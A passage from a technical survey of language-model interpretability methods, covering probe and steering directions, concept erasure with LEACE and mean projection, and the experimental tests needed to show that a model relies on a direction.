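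*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking of sparse autoencoders. Wu and colleagues themselves point out that the automatic labels they used often miss what a unit represents. That criticism doesn't apply to the comparison between the linear probe and the difference of means, because both used the same labelled examples.

For some concepts, the same direction can both detect a behaviour and change it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a single direction that detected whether a model would write plain JSON or wrap it in formatting marks and, when added, switched the model from one to the other. But a direction that separated real from invented entities perfectly (AUROC 1.000) lay about 83 degrees from the direction that made the model refuse to answer. The paper warns against using the angle between detecting and steering directions to predict whether a detector will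 steer, because many different directions can detect the same behaviour.

### Erasing a direction

Researchers can also test a direction by removing it. The simplest method subtracts the activation h's component along a direction w of length 1, leaving h − (h·w)w. If w is a probe's weight vector, much of the information can remain. In the two-dimensional example, removing the discriminant leaves a direction at right angles to it that still separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.75. Removing the mean difference makes the class means equal, and no linear probe can then do better than chance.

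LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and others introduced in 2023, also makes the means coincide, but changes the activations as little as possible on average. *LIBERTy* (2026) describes it as the state of the art. For a property with two classes, its formula comes to

h − Δμ · [w·(h − μ)] / (w·Δμ)

where w is the discriminant and μ is the average activation. LEACE thus uses the discriminant to read how much of the property an activation contains, and subtracts that amount along the mean difference. Each direction does the job it is good at.

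Removing only one direction is a big advantage over Elazar and colleagues' procedure, which can remove hundreds. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) replaces their repeated removal with the two methods in its title. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes for whether an answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.94 in five models. A method that searches for the single most damaging projection lowered this to about 0.5, or chance, in all five, whereas 32 rounds of repeated probing and removal lowered it only to 0.58 to 0.75.

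These figures describe only the probes. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested BERT's behaviour after erasing three concepts at each layer, and compared the results with random erasures of the same size. The effects were specific to the expected tasks in 8 of 11 checks. Erasing negation at layer 6 cut accuracy on a task that depends on negation from 59% to 45.7%, but erasing it in the deep layers helped slightly on average. A test at a single layer could therefore have suggested either that erasing negation hurts performance or that it helps.

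Truth poses an additional problem for erasure. *LIBERTy* applies LEACE only to medical symptoms, because a symptom can be absent, whereas erasing a person's gender or occupation has no obvious meaning. Truth is like gender and occupation in this respect, because a factual statement is either true or false. Erasing the truth direction moves the statement's activation to a midpoint that may not correspond to any ordinary statement, so it is unclear what the model should do next. Linear erasure may also leave information that a nonlinear classifier can read, and *MANCE* (2026) uses nonlinear probes to remove more of it.

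### Evidence that a model uses a direction

A successful push shows that the model's output responds to the direction, but the model may not rely on that direction without the push. In the two-dimensional example, the output of later layers might change sharply when the second coordinate is 32 standard deviations from its mean, but not change when that coordinate varies within its normal range. Pushes give stronger evidence if they keep activations within the range that ordinary texts produce.

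Success also has to be measured independently of the probe. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports near-perfect control, but counts a push as successful when the probe's probability ends up above 0.9999 or below 0.0001. Adding αw to an activation raises its score w·h by α‖w‖², so a large enough α will nearly always achieve this unless the model's computation undoes the change before the probe reads the activation. Some pushes had strengths as high as 249. The result is therefore little evidence of how the pushes affect what the model writes.

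Steering with a probe's direction may change the output as intended only because that direction overlaps with another one. For example, a truth direction that overlaps with a caution direction could make answers more accurate by making them vaguer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) offers a way to check for this by removing from the steering direction whatever it shares with the suspected alternatives and then steering again. If the effect disappears, it depended on the shared part.

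The most convincing case would combine several of these tests. Removing the direction from the model's activations on ordinary inputs should impair behaviour that depends on the property more than removing random directions of the same size does, and should leave other behaviour mostly intact. Replacing the value along the direction on one input with the value from another should change the output to match. For example, swapping the values along a truth direction between a true and a false statement about cities should change which one the model labels true, but not its answers about the cities' populations.

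A failed push is also hard to interpret, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, strength or measure. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) therefore requires a positive control, a case where the same kind of experiment does detect an effect. It added and removed empathy directions across all layers and found at most partial shifts in automated empathy scores, although earlier work by Tigges and others had changed sentiment with the same kind of intervention. A removal may also fail because another part of the model holds a copy of the information. Shilov and colleagues found this kind of redundancy among neurons.
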